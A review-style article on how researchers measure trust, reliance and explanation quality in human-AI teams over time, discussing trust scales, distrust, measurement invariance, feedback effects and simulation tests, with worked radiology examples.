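# Measuring trust and explanation quality over time in human-AI teams

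## Trust, reliance and explanation quality as things to measure

In human-AI teaming, people and AI systems do separate parts of a shared task and depend on each other to finish it. Researchers want to know how much people trust the AI, how much they rely on it, and whether its explanations help them. The answers change as people gain experience, so a single questionnaire at the end of a project misses most of what happened. Repeated measurements are hard to interpret, because a trust score may change due to the person, the AI, or just the cases that came up that day.

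Take a radiologist who reads about thirty chest X-rays a day with an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the film. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eleven such radiologists in Thailand, each with four years of daily use. Several described the same routine: look at the film, form a preliminary diagnosis, open the AI's output, then go back to the film and compare. On her first case the radiologist knows the system only by reputation and perhaps from a training session. By the hundredth, three or four working days later, she may have seen it mistake a nipple shadow or an electrocardiogram lead for disease, and may have seen it catch something she had missed. She rechecks the findings it tends to get wrong and moves faster through the rest. The software can be exactly the same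 on both days. (The interviewees were recalling how they had learned. Nobody had recorded what they expected at the start.)

She has acquired a mental model, a working idea of how the AI behaves and where it fails. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee's report on research needs for the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes mental models as what people use to explain how a system works and predict what it will do next. A wrong prediction, called an expectation violation, gives her a reason to revise the model, and her trust may change too. Measurements of one user's trust over many cases, sessions or months form a trust trajectory.

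### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Most of this field uses the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve that person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another human. Because the definition requires vulnerability, someone who does not depend on the AI for anything has no occasion to trust it.

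In an older definition from research on organisations, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. This willingness is an intention, which Lee and See deliberately distinguished from an attitude. They borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence all affect the steps after the attitude. A researcher who defines trust as the intention or the behaviour will therefore count the effects of a heavy workload as a loss of trust. *Trust Us*, a paper that tries to reconcile the two definitions, proposes that a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against perceived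 risk.

The grounds for trust also differ between people and machines. Mayer and colleagues named ability, integrity and benevolence as grounds for trusting people. For automation, Lee and See replaced these with performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). They also reported, from research on trust between people, that trust tends to be robust when it has several grounds and volatile when it has only one. Two radiologists who give the AI the same trust score could therefore react quite differently to its next mistake if one has several grounds for trusting it and the other has only one.

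Trustworthiness is how well the AI performs and behaves, whatever the user believes. The radiologist's trust can diverge from it. One interviewee said that an AI which keeps misreading the same obvious things "feels unreliable", and a radiologist who feels that way may also discount its warnings of a collapsed lung, even if those warnings are excellent. The US standards agency NIST said in a 2021 draft that a system can meet all its technical requirements and still fail to win its users' trust.

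Reliance is observable behaviour, in which a person follows the AI's output or lets it act. Lee and See noted that operators sometimes trust automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. People can also rely on an AI without trusting it. One of the Thai radiologists described colleagues who accept the AI's reading because "they're afraid to argue with it", which an observer counting accepted findings would mistake for trust.

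Reliance can also fail to match trustworthiness. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give examples of both from simpler automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a malfunctioning navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of having them.

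*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) compared how much clinicians trusted AI advice with whether they accepted it. In the experiment, 59 nurses and 9 physicians reviewed 21 fictional patients in a row, each with a diagnosis and recommendation that GPT-4 had drafted in advance. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust from 1 to 7 before learning whether it was correct. After statistical adjustment, trust ratings were about 0.77 points lower for wrong advice than for correct advice, yet participants still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748).

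The experiment shows that clinicians can accept a great deal of bad advice even when their average trust in it is lower. The averages do not establish that clinicians noticed the errors and went along with them anyway because, as Choudhury and colleagues say, the people who gave low ratings need not be the people who accepted the advice. The trust score also averaged three questions, one of which asked how likely the participant was to act on the advice. That is an intention in Lee and See's chain, so even a score that partly measured intention left much of the behaviour unexplained. The error rate was also unrealistic, since no working hospital would keep a system that was wrong more than half the time.

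Calibrated trust is trust that matches the AI's real ability in a given situation. Lee and See added two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes levels of ability. A user whose trust barely moves between a poor system and a very good one has low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. The radiologist who said "We know which findings it's good or weak at" was claiming functional specificity, and an overall trust score would not show this. These properties don't guarantee good decisions. The National Academies committee pointed to research in which calibration made no difference because the person and the automation tended to succeed and fail on the same cases. People can also sensibly rely on an AI that is worse than they are if doing so frees their attention for something more important.

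### Which parts of trust experience can change

Hoff and Bashir (2015) divided trust in automation into three layers, which McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. Age, gender, culture and personality shape it, and it is fairly stable. Situational trust varies with the difficulty and risk of the task, the amount of other work, and the user's mood, attention, self-confidence and expertise. Learned trust comes from experience of how the technology performs. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains that Hoff and Bashir split learned trust into initial trust, which a person brings to a system before using it, and dynamic trust, which forms during use.

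A hundred X-rays can change dynamic learned trust most directly. Initial learned trust is fully formed before the first film and sets the starting point for later changes. Situational trust varies from film to film even when the radiologist has learned nothing about the AI, for example because she is tired. It can also change slowly as her expertise and self-confidence grow with practice. Researchers can usually treat dispositional trust as constant within one study, but this assumption is less certain over a career. Lee and See cite a 1996 study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did, though people who become pilots may differ from students in other ways.

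According to research that Lee and See review, a person's disposition to trust matters most while a situation is still ambiguous, and matters less as a relationship develops. The same question may therefore capture mostly disposition and reputation at case 1, but mostly experience at case 100.

The clinical experiment contains rough counterparts of all three layers. Each additional point of prior intention to use AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.39 points more trust in the individual recommendations. Trust was 0.47 points lower for cases that participants found harder. Trust in the preceding recommendation also predicted trust in the current one, which looks like learning. Choudhury and colleagues are rightly cautious about this interpretation, because people who habitually give high ratings would produce the same pattern.

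### What an explanation is, and three ways for it to be good

The National Academies committee defines an explanation as information about the rationale behind an action or decision. An explanation usually comes afterwards and should improve the recipient's mental model. The committee distinguishes it from display transparency, which shows in real time what the system is doing.

Explanations take several forms. Feature weights show how much each input pushed the result up or down. *Investigating Trust in Human-AI Collaboration for a Speech-Based Data Analytics Task* (Tutul, Nirjhar and Chaspari, 2024) studied people with a background in psychology who judged speakers' anxiety with an explainable machine-learning model that used features such as the tone and rhythm of speech. A heatmap on an X-ray does something similar for regions of the image. Example-based explanations present comparable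 cases. Written explanations give the reasons in sentences, and one AI expert in the Thai study imagined a miniature radiology report that would mention a diffuse haziness in the right lung, suggestive of pneumonia. Any of these forms can be local, explaining one decision, or global, explaining what the model has learned in general.

Explanation quality has three senses, and they need separate measurements.

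- **Truth to the system.** The explanation should describe what really produced the output. Written reasons from language models are a particular worry, because, as Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, observe, fluent text can conceal weak grounding in evidence.
- **Understanding by this user.** The early expert system MYCIN explained itself with a trace of the rules it had followed. That is about as true to the system as an explanation can get, and still the National Academies report judges such traces unsatisfactory. At worst they present reasoning that the recipient cannot follow.
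- **Usefulness for the decision.** A heatmap for suspected tuberculosis might be accurate and perfectly clear. It would still leave out the patient's history, which radiologists typically need for that diagnosis.

Interpretability is how well a given user can understand and predict what the AI does and why. It is mainly a measure of understanding, and researchers test it by asking users to predict or explain the AI's behaviour. Trust is a poor substitute for any of these measurements. The National Academies committee cites studies in which explanations raised trust, at the risk of over-reliance, even when they gave the recipient no meaningful new information.

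An explanation also becomes less useful as the user learns. A note that the AI often confuses nipple shadows with nodules could save a radiologist from an error in her first week, but by her second month it is clutter. An adaptive explanation changes in content, order, detail or timing based on what the system has learned about the user. To adapt well, the system needs some measure of what she already knows.

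### Teammate or tool

The National Academies committee holds that an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on roles and responsibilities and works interdependently with the other members. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of 76 empirical articles, also required some self-directed behaviour. McGrath and colleagues add that the collaboration must extend beyond a single interaction, with human and machine responding to each other's input and feedback.

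Critics worry that calling an AI a "teammate" suggests that it is humanlike or that nobody fully controls it. The committee replies that dogs and their handlers make good teams, that designers should avoid humanlike features because they mislead, and that who controls whom is a separate question from who is on the team. This answers the objection about appearances, but it does less to address a worry about accountability. A human colleague who gives bad advice can lose a reputation or a licence, and Lou and colleagues worry that shared norms and accountability do not bind an AI as they do human teammates.

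The advice in the GPT-4 experiment came from a tool by McGrath and colleagues' standard, because its text was fixed in advance and could not respond to anyone. The Thai radiologists' system is a borderline case. The radiologists called it a "second opinion" and a friend who double-checks, but they were still asking for a simple way to report its mistakes. Whether researchers call a system a tool or a teammate affects what they measure. It may be enough to measure whether people follow a tool when they should, but the National Academies committee also wants measures of cooperation for a teammate, such as whether members adjust their own goals when those conflict with the team's.

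### Signals, time scales and context

Users give evidence of their trust through overt and implicit feedback. Overt feedback is what they deliberately tell the system or the researcher, including trust ratings, answers and corrections. Implicit feedback consists of signals they give without being asked, such as choices, delays, overrides, gaze and heart rate. A radiologist gives overt feedback by pressing a button marked "wrong" and implicit feedback by silently dismissing the finding. Overt signals are easier to interpret but take effort to give. One AI expert in the Thai study pointed out that one extra click per case adds up to a hundred over a hundred cases. Implicit signals take almost no effort from the user but are far more ambiguous. Tutul and colleagues found that questionnaire trust was positively correlated with agreement with the AI, a simple reliance measure, but such a correlation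 can exist even if many people report trust that doesn't match their behavior.

The interval between measurements determines which changes a study can detect. Ratings on every case can reveal a drop after one bad recommendation. In one of the two case series that Choudhury and colleagues used, mean trust fell from 5.38 on the fourth case to 3.56 on the fifth, where the first wrong recommendation appeared. Participants had not yet learned that it was wrong, so the fall reflects how the case and its advice looked to them. By the end of the session, mean trust was 3.21 in one group and 4.32 in the other, although both series contained 11 errors.

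Updates, new instructions from the developer, additional tools and stored memories can all change an AI agent's behaviour over months. Lou and colleagues warn that the "same" agent may not follow the same decision policy from one interaction to the next. If a monthly survey doesn't record the software version, researchers could mistake the effect of an update for a change in how willing people are to trust the AI.

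Context covers task difficulty, stakes, workload, expertise and interface, all of which change what a measurement means. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 survey of 57 clinicians, 75% trusted AI for stable ward patients but only 44% trusted it for the critically ill. A doctor who moved from the ward to intensive care halfway through a study could therefore report less trust even if her opinion of the AI had not changed.

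One group in the GPT-4 experiment had 45 seconds per case and left 50 decisions unanswered. Choudhury and colleagues counted these as rejections, which put the rejection rate for correct advice at 16.5% across both groups; without them it was 13.2%. A missing answer might mean distrust, slow reading or an interruption. Each measurement therefore needs a record of the time available, the software version, whether the advice was correct, the difficulty and risk of the case, the user's experience, and what was on the screen.

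## Questionnaires, repeated ratings and requested feedback

Trust is an attitude, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask people about it. Researchers must choose the questions, decide how often to repeat them, and check whether an answer in the third month means the same as one on the first day. Asking for feedback can also change the answers. For example, users asked to spend an hour correcting an AI's mistakes may think worse of the AI than users who only glanced at the mistakes.

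### The main trust scales

The most common trust questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. The review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) found it in 17 of the 128 most cited articles, while most other questionnaires appeared in only one or two. Users rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". The other five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Some researchers reverse the distrust answers, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve. Others report separate averages for trust and distrust.

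Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019) has 19 items. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review, lists subscales for reliability and competence, understanding, familiarity, the developers' intentions, and trust itself, which Körber measures with statements such as "I trust the system". Researchers can analyse each subscale separately or average all 19 items. The average could mislead in a study that follows people over time, because familiarity tends to grow with use and could raise the score even if nobody trusted the system more.

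Hoffman and colleagues wrote a shorter trust scale for explainable AI, with eight statements about matters such as whether the tool is predictable and reliable. One of them, about being wary of the tool, comes from Jian's scale. (Their separate scale for satisfaction with explanations measures something else.)

Many studies measure trust with a single item. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, asked people how far they agreed that "I would trust this model to correctly categorize my boss's emails". A single item takes only a few seconds to answer, which matters if people see it a hundred times. But researchers can't check whether the answer is consistent with answers to other questions about trust, and if a user misreads the item, there are no others to help offset the mistake.

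An older two-item measure by Lee and Moray subtracts a user's rating of their self-confidence from their rating of trust in the automation. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a 2024 study of face matching, used it before and after people worked with an algorithm. Suppose a user starts with trust of 5 and self-confidence of 4, for a score of +1. If practice at the task then raises her self-confidence to 6, the score falls to −1 even though her trust in the AI has not changed. Anyone who uses this measure repeatedly should keep both ratings as well as the difference.

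### Is distrust just low trust?

Jian and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 between trust and distrust ratings and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one scale. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether this also holds for AI, using 1,485 participants in the United States. Each participant watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, one performing well and the other badly. The bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the bad chatbot claimed that 50 was bigger than 5,000. Participants filled in Jian's questionnaire after each video.

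This time the correlation was −0.70. A statistical model with two underlying attitudes, trust and distrust, fitted the answers clearly better than a model with one. On one index of misfit, the two-attitude model scored 0.103 and the single-attitude model 0.157. Both missed the target of below 0.06, but the two-attitude model met the targets on two other indices. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate averages for trust and distrust and never combining them. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found the scale valid for AI, but they score all 12 items as one mean.

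The two-attitude result could be an effect of wording. The distrust statements are also the negatively worded ones, and people sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly. That alone can make a group of items look like a separate attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that there are theoretical reasons to separate distrust from trust regardless of wording.

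The theory comes from research on organisations and holds that people trust when they expect something good from the other party and distrust when they expect harm, and that they can expect both or neither. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, favour this view but report that there have been few attempts to test it and that much of the work on it repeats common-sense assumptions. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. This example is weak because poems and references are different functions, and one ordinary trust question about each would capture the whole situation.

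A better argument for two scores is that new users have no grounds for either trust or distrust. Suppose a new user averages 2 on the trust items and 2 on the distrust items. With the distrust answers reversed, the overall mean is 3.67. A few months later, the same user has seen the AI do very well and very badly, and averages 5 on trust and 6.2 on distrust. The overall mean is still 3.67, so a researcher with only the combined score would report no change. Keeping two scores makes sense whether or not distrust is a separate attitude, since researchers can combine them later.

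### Asking the same question again

Most studies don't have this problem because participants rate their trust only once. This was the case in 88 of the 128 articles reviewed in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*.

How often to ask depends partly on how much work each answer takes. A radiologist who completed Jian's 12-item scale after each of 100 X-rays would answer 1,200 questions. McGrath and colleagues produced a short form because 12 items are often impractical for frequent use. Studies can also mix long and short measures. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave people a 30-item questionnaire before and after a task, and three quick sliders for each case during it.

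Researchers can ask for trust ratings at fixed intervals or after particular events. Ratings at fixed intervals, such as every Friday or every 20 cases, give a fair picture of ordinary use and make it easy to compare users, but they can miss a fall in trust that recovers before the next rating. Asking after an error or an override catches the fall, but it collects ratings mainly at bad moments, which makes average trust look too low. Researchers can correct for this by also asking after some similar cases where nothing went wrong. They also need to record whether the user already knew the outcome when giving the rating. In a hospital, the correct diagnosis may arrive weeks later, and ratings given before and after it arrives measure different things.

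Users answer more hastily as they tire. If ratings fall over a session, it can be hard to tell whether users have learned that the AI is worse than they thought or are tired of the question. Showing the cases in random order rules out the explanation that the hard ones all came last, but it does not separate learning from fatigue. One way to separate them is to have some users work through the same cases but start rating only near the end.

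Users also remember their previous ratings. Someone who gave a 5 on the last case may start from 5 and adjust a little, so their ratings change more smoothly than their actual trust. This could partly explain why Choudhury and colleagues found that each trust rating predicted the next. A slider that starts blank each time should help a little. Some people never change their rating, which is a problem for mathematical models of trust.

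Trust ratings can also be hard to interpret. Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, point out that nobody knows how a 5 on a seven-point scale differs from a 6, or whether the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 4 to 5. They also ask how to compare the same trust rating for a self-driving car when failure means a delay and when it means a passenger's death. Repeated ratings add another difficulty, because a user's standards can change. A radiologist might give a 5 on her first day because the AI seems to work, and another 5 three months later because it is right about everything except nipple shadows. The identical scores would not show that her opinion had become far better informed.

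Some questions use units whose meaning is more stable over time. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a scale for trust in robots that asks people to estimate the percentage of the time that a robot will do certain things. An estimate that a robot will be right 90% of the time should mean much the same in March as in January. However, such an estimate is a belief about performance, which Lee and See treat as a source of trust, not as trust itself.

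### Measurement invariance

A scale has measurement invariance over time if people with the same underlying trust would be expected to give the same answers at every wave (round of measurement). Without it, scores may change even if trust has stayed the same.

The usual test treats each answer as the sum of a few parts:

answer = baseline + (loading × trust) + noise

Comparing average trust between waves requires three conditions, which researchers check in order. They first check that the same items group together at each wave. Then they check that each item's loading, which is how much the answer changes per unit of trust, is the same at every wave. Finally, they check that each item's baseline, which is how high people tend to answer at a given level of trust, is also the same at every wave.

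Suppose a hospital asks a radiologist to rate three statements in her first week and again in her third month. In between, she takes a course that teaches doctors to be wary of every AI system as good practice, but her trust in this particular AI stays the same.

| Statement | Week 1 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is reliable | 5 | 5 |
| I am confident in the AI | 5 | 5 |
| I am wary of the AI | 3, reversed to 5 | 6, reversed to 2 |
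| Mean trust score | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Her score dropped by a full point because the course changed how she understands the word "wary". In the equation, the baseline of the third item has moved. Researchers could not tell this from one radiologist's answers, because she might really have become suspicious. With several hundred users, they could see that people who gave the same answers to the first two statements answered the third differently after the course than before it. They could then give that item a separate baseline at each wave, or leave it out of both scores.

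The test cannot distinguish a real change in trust from a shift in which the baselines of all the items move together by a similar amount. A radiologist who becomes stricter about every statement will therefore appear to trust the AI less. A single-item rating cannot be tested this way, since there is no other item to compare it with.

Researchers can also break invariance by rewording the questions. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the validated questionnaires they use. *Motivation to interaction media*, a 2023 study of vehicle interfaces, replaced "the system" in Jian's statements with "the interaction mode". Another 2023 review, *Trust in automated vehicles*, advises keeping the original wording where possible and checking the stability of learned trust in longitudinal studies. Scharowski and colleagues' results do not show that Jian's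 scale is invariant over months of use, because their participants rated two short videos in one sitting.

### Does experience improve calibration?

Ventura and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses that telling lay users about an AI's limitations would bring their trust closer to the AI's real performance, and that experience would do the same.

The study asked 418 people in the UK to assess predictions from a real image classifier for distinguishing melanoma from harmless moles. Each participant saw 15 cases in a fixed panel that showed the skin image, a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the pixels that had influenced it. For each case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and to estimate its accuracy. The most accurate estimators earned a £1.50 bonus.

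Before starting, participants received one of five introductions. One had no examples. Three showed confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The last added a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's output. Participants also received one of five sets of cases, and the AI's performance differed between sets.

People who saw the demonstration of the system's limitations gave trust ratings about six points higher than people who saw no examples (73 against 67). Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between the ratings and six benchmarks of real performance. Trust calibration differed significantly between these two groups on only three of the six benchmarks. The demonstration group did not differ reliably in trust from the groups that saw ordinary examples, so more information of any kind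 may have mattered as much as learning about limitations.

The study found no evidence that experience improved calibration. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case in one analysis, but this effect was no longer significant once the model included the type of introduction. The direct test, a model of calibration over the 15 cases, could not produce reliable estimates, so the hypothesis remains largely untested. Participants also had little chance to learn from experience, because they were not told which of the 15 predictions were right.

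Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in trust calibration, and the introduction about 3%. Much of that difference may come from how calibration is calculated. If every participant gave a trust rating of 70 regardless of the cases, people whose AI was 70% accurate would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose AI was 90% accurate would be 20 points off. The set of cases would appear to have a large effect even though it hadn't changed anyone's trust. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the raw trust ratings, which don't have this problem.

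Participants' ratings on the three sliders were strongly correlated, at 0.93 for trust and trustworthiness, 0.91 for trustworthiness and estimated accuracy, and 0.87 for trust and estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues merged trust and trustworthiness into one measure. People may not naturally separate these ideas, or they may have moved three similar sliders to similar places to get through the task. The bonus may also have encouraged them to treat all three as questions about accuracy. Whatever the reason, a researcher who collects a quick trust rating on every prediction may be getting little more than a guess at whether the prediction is correct.

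### When asking for corrections changes trust

Many systems prompt users to correct the system's mistakes. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested how this affects users. They showed 153 online workers 90 images in three rounds, with boxes around the human faces that an AI had supposedly found. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand and put errors in 18 images. Some participants only said whether each result was right. Others also fixed the boxes, believing that the AI would learn from their corrections between rounds. Over the three rounds, the system got better for some participants and stayed the same or got worse for others.

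People who made corrections trusted the system less than those who didn't, and thought it less accurate, even when it improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an error takes effort and makes the error easier to remember. But the groups also differed in other ways, since the people making corrections believed the AI was updating and had to wait 45 seconds after each round while it supposedly did so.

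A follow-up study, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), independently varied whether people made corrections and whether they believed the system updated. It had 107 participants and held accuracy at 80%. Neither factor significantly affected trust or perceived accuracy, though the effect of corrections on perceived accuracy came close to significance. People who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse. The abstract still describes lower trust and perceived accuracy as findings, which is stronger than these tests support. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 data, so the study was not an independent replication.

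The same paper reports two experiments with a simple, working text classifier, which sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that most influenced each decision. Neither correcting the label nor editing the word list affected trust among 144 online workers or 94 students. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, while deciding whether an image contains a face is not. They may be right, but the tasks also differed in difficulty, length and whether the AI explained itself.

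Perceived accuracy changed in all three experiments, although real accuracy stayed at 80%. Over the rounds, perceived accuracy fell for the face detector and rose for the text classifier. Researchers who measured only users' perceptions would have reported that the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better.

Smith-Renner and colleagues found that asking for feedback could raise trust. Their participants reviewed 20 emails that a simple classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. Some gave no feedback, some corrected or confirmed the label, and some told the system which words should matter. Half also saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. One experiment, with 178 people, used a classifier that was right on 15 of the 20 emails, and the other, with 180 people, used one that was right on 18.

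With the weak classifier, giving feedback reduced frustration and increased trust, while seeing explanations increased frustration and reduced trust. Many participants saw from the highlighted words that the classifier was relying on the wrong things. With the better classifier, participants who had to suggest words without seeing explanations trusted it less than those who neither gave feedback nor saw explanations.

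With the weak classifier, people who suggested words trusted the system more than people who gave no feedback, yet rated its accuracy lower. One likely reason is that they expected it to improve. The researchers had told them that the system would learn from their feedback after the 20 emails, and the trust question asked about future use. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had already seen what happened after their corrections. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. The weak-classifier result also shows that trust and perceived accuracy do not always rise together, although they were very highly correlated in the skin-lesion study.

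Asking users for feedback can therefore change the attitude that a researcher is trying to measure. The size and direction of the effect depend on how good the system is, what the user has to do, and whether the user expects the work to be worthwhile. These experiments tested only requests for corrections, so we can't tell from them whether trust questionnaires or asking people to think aloud would have the same effect. Even the comparison groups in Honeycutt and colleagues' studies had to judge every output, so no participant used the AI without being asked to evaluate it. Researchers who plan to ask for a trust rating on every case could randomly assign some users to be asked only at the end, then compare the two groups' final ratings and how often they overrode the AI.

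## Tests of what users understand from an explanation

An explanation can raise a user's trust in an AI without teaching the user anything about it. To find out what users have learned, researchers can ask them whether the explanation satisfied them, question them about how the AI works, or have them predict its next output. Researchers can also evaluate the explanation without users, by having experts judge it or by checking it against the model. These methods often produce different results for the same explanation, partly because people can think they understand an AI much better than they do.

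### Ways to measure explanation quality

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents one instrument for experts and another for users. The experts' instrument is a checklist of properties such as clarity and precision. Independent judges fill it in, not the system's developers. The checklist takes little effort and can catch a sloppy explanation before any user sees it. But the judges can only guess at what the user needs and already knows, and Hoffman and colleagues point out that what counts as an explanation depends on both.

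Users rate explanations with the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. After working with the AI, they rate statements such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail." The scale is designed to measure how well users feel they understand the AI, which is how Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction. The evidence for the scale is thin. Ratings were consistent across the statements (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.86), but only eight volunteers tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. They gave the good ones an average of 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The bad explanations were also sparse and full of irrelevant details, so we don't know how users would rate an explanation that reads well but is wrong.

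Faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model and involve no users, so they can't measure what users understand. For instance, if the explanation names age as the reason for a diagnosis, researchers can change the patient's age and see whether the diagnosis changes. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that a simplified explanation of a complex model can never be perfectly faithful, since it would then be the model itself. A language model can also give a different answer and a different explanation when it is asked the same question again, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is not definitive evidence of faithfulness.

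Comprehension questions test users' knowledge directly. In an experiment, *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) had people rate how relevant each feature of a document, such as its word count or year of creation, was to an AI's decision. These answers show which part of a user's mental model is wrong. However, someone can know that a feature matters without knowing when or in which direction it affects the decision.

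In a simulation test, the user predicts the AI's output for a particular case. The case can be new or a changed version of one the user has already seen. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a simple version of the second kind. The predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the model's new answer, once without the explanation and once with it. Any improvement is due to the explanation, as long as a second look at the question doesn't help by itself.

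Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that random edits to a case can produce patients who make no medical sense, and that changing a single feature can't show whether the explanation captures how features work together. A new case that differs too much from the original tests something other than the explanation. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea. Asking someone to predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mostly tests what they know about the model's beliefs about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues avoided these problems by using real records that differed from the original in at most two features.

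### A worked simulation test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether explanations help a newly hired radiologist predict what its AI will do. In each test, she looks at 20 new X-rays without explanations and predicts whether the AI will mark a nodule on each one. The researchers have picked ten X-rays that the AI gets right and ten that it gets wrong. She takes a test before using the AI, after a day of working with its explanations, and again after a week away from it.

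| Her correct predictions | Before | After | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (of 10) | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| AI wrong (of 10) | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Total (of 20) | 10 | 16 | 14 |

The test needs to include X-rays that the AI gets wrong. A radiologist who read every X-ray correctly but knew nothing about the AI, and assumed that it would agree with her, would score ten on the first row and zero on the second. If the test contained only cases that the AI gets right, she would appear to understand the AI completely.

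Mayne and colleagues score such tests with a normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If we take her first test as the accuracy without explanations, her gain is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60 on the day and (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40 a week later.

But she may have improved for other reasons. She spent a day looking at X-rays, which could have made her a better radiologist, and she could have picked up some of the AI's habits by watching it. The hospital therefore needs a control group that sees the same X-rays, AI outputs and correct diagnoses. This group reads a note in place of each explanation, equal in length, that teaches the same radiology but contains nothing about the AI. A group that read no notes would not be enough, because an explanation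 such as "this shadow is a nipple, not a nodule" also teaches medicine.

Suppose the control group averages 10, then 12, then 12 out of 20. If 0.60 is therefore used as the accuracy without explanations, the gain falls to (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50 on the day and (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25 a week later. Both groups should also diagnose some X-rays themselves. If they do this equally well, skill at diagnosing X-rays can't explain why one group predicts the AI better. The hospital would also need many radiologists in each group, since chance alone can easily change one person's score by two X-rays out of 20.

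*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether explanations helped people make better decisions later, without help. The 189 participants chose the ages at which fictional Americans should claim their Social Security pensions. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answers afterwards. One group also read informative explanations (for example, that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments). A second group read empty explanations, which only repeated that a certain age would bring the most benefits, and a third group got no explanations. On ten new scenarios without help, the informative group was wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the empty group and 2.87 for the group with no explanations. The informative group's error was statistically significantly lower than the empty group's, but its difference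 from the group with no explanations was not significant. The informative group did earn significantly more in accuracy bonuses than either of the others.

Shymanski and colleagues treat these scores as a measure of people's mental models. But the "AI" was an online pension calculator whose answers were correct by definition, and the researchers wrote its explanations. A participant who had learned how pensions work would get the same score as one who had learned how the system works. The experiment shows that good explanations can teach a task, but it provides little evidence about whether people learned when to doubt the AI.

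### Liking an explanation and understanding it

People who read empty explanations were as satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, as people who read informative ones. This rating was rather general, since one of its three statements was "I enjoyed the AI agent." People who made smaller errors gave higher scores on a more specific rating of how much the explanations had helped. They may have been able to tell when an explanation had helped them. But the ratings came after the test, so people who found the test easy may have credited the explanations.

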